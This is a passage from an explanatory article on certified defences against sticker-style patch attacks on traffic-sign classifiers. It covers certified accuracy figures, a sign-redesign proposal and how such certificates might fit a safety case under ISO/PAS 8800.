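| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | 1 altered patch | 3 altered patches | 5 altered patches |
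|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 90% | 77% | 64% |
| ImageNette | about 94% | 96% | 89% | 84% |
| ImageNet-100 | 70% | 86% | 74% | 63% |

These guarantees cover much larger changes than any certified radius for a saliency map does, because the attacker may change the chosen patches arbitrarily. But the patches are so small that, on a 60-centimetre sign that fills the image, a square sticker 8 centimetres wide would touch between 9 and 16 of them, more than the experiments allowed.

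The list has the same length with or without an attack, so it can't be used to detect one. It could help an investigator who already knows that the label was wrong. But the certificate for an image depends on the votes and scores before the attack, and the investigator may have only the altered image. In that case, the average rates from a test set are the best available guide.

Traffic signs may also be difficult for such ensembles. *RED* (2024) reports that current signs in the GTSRB and LISA datasets typically need a relatively large visible area to be read correctly, whereas each of Wang and Jia's copies shows only 5% of the image. *RED* proposes changing the signs instead, using an algorithm to design a background pattern for each type of sign so that every small patch is enough to identify it. A sticker would then leave plenty of readable patches, but road authorities would have to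 replace their signs.

### A place in the safety case

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) specification *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) addresses the risk that inadequate outputs from an AI system lead a vehicle to behave unsafely. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds.

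The document describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. ISO states that the document doesn't cover the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. A manufacturer who wants to use certified maps as evidence would therefore have to explain how the maps' stability reduces the risk of an accident.

The contents list of an ISO draft from August 2024 includes sections on choosing metrics and thresholds and on deriving safety requirements. For a certified map, the metric could be the radius or the guaranteed top-k overlap, but a threshold would be hard to justify. Neither Gu and colleagues nor Anani and colleagues tested whether a network misclassifies fewer signs when its maps have stronger certificates. A manufacturer could test this by comparing certificates computed before release with the network's errors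 on later road images. A certificate for the label itself is more directly connected to safety, because a wrong label can make the vehicle exceed a speed limit or enter a closed road.
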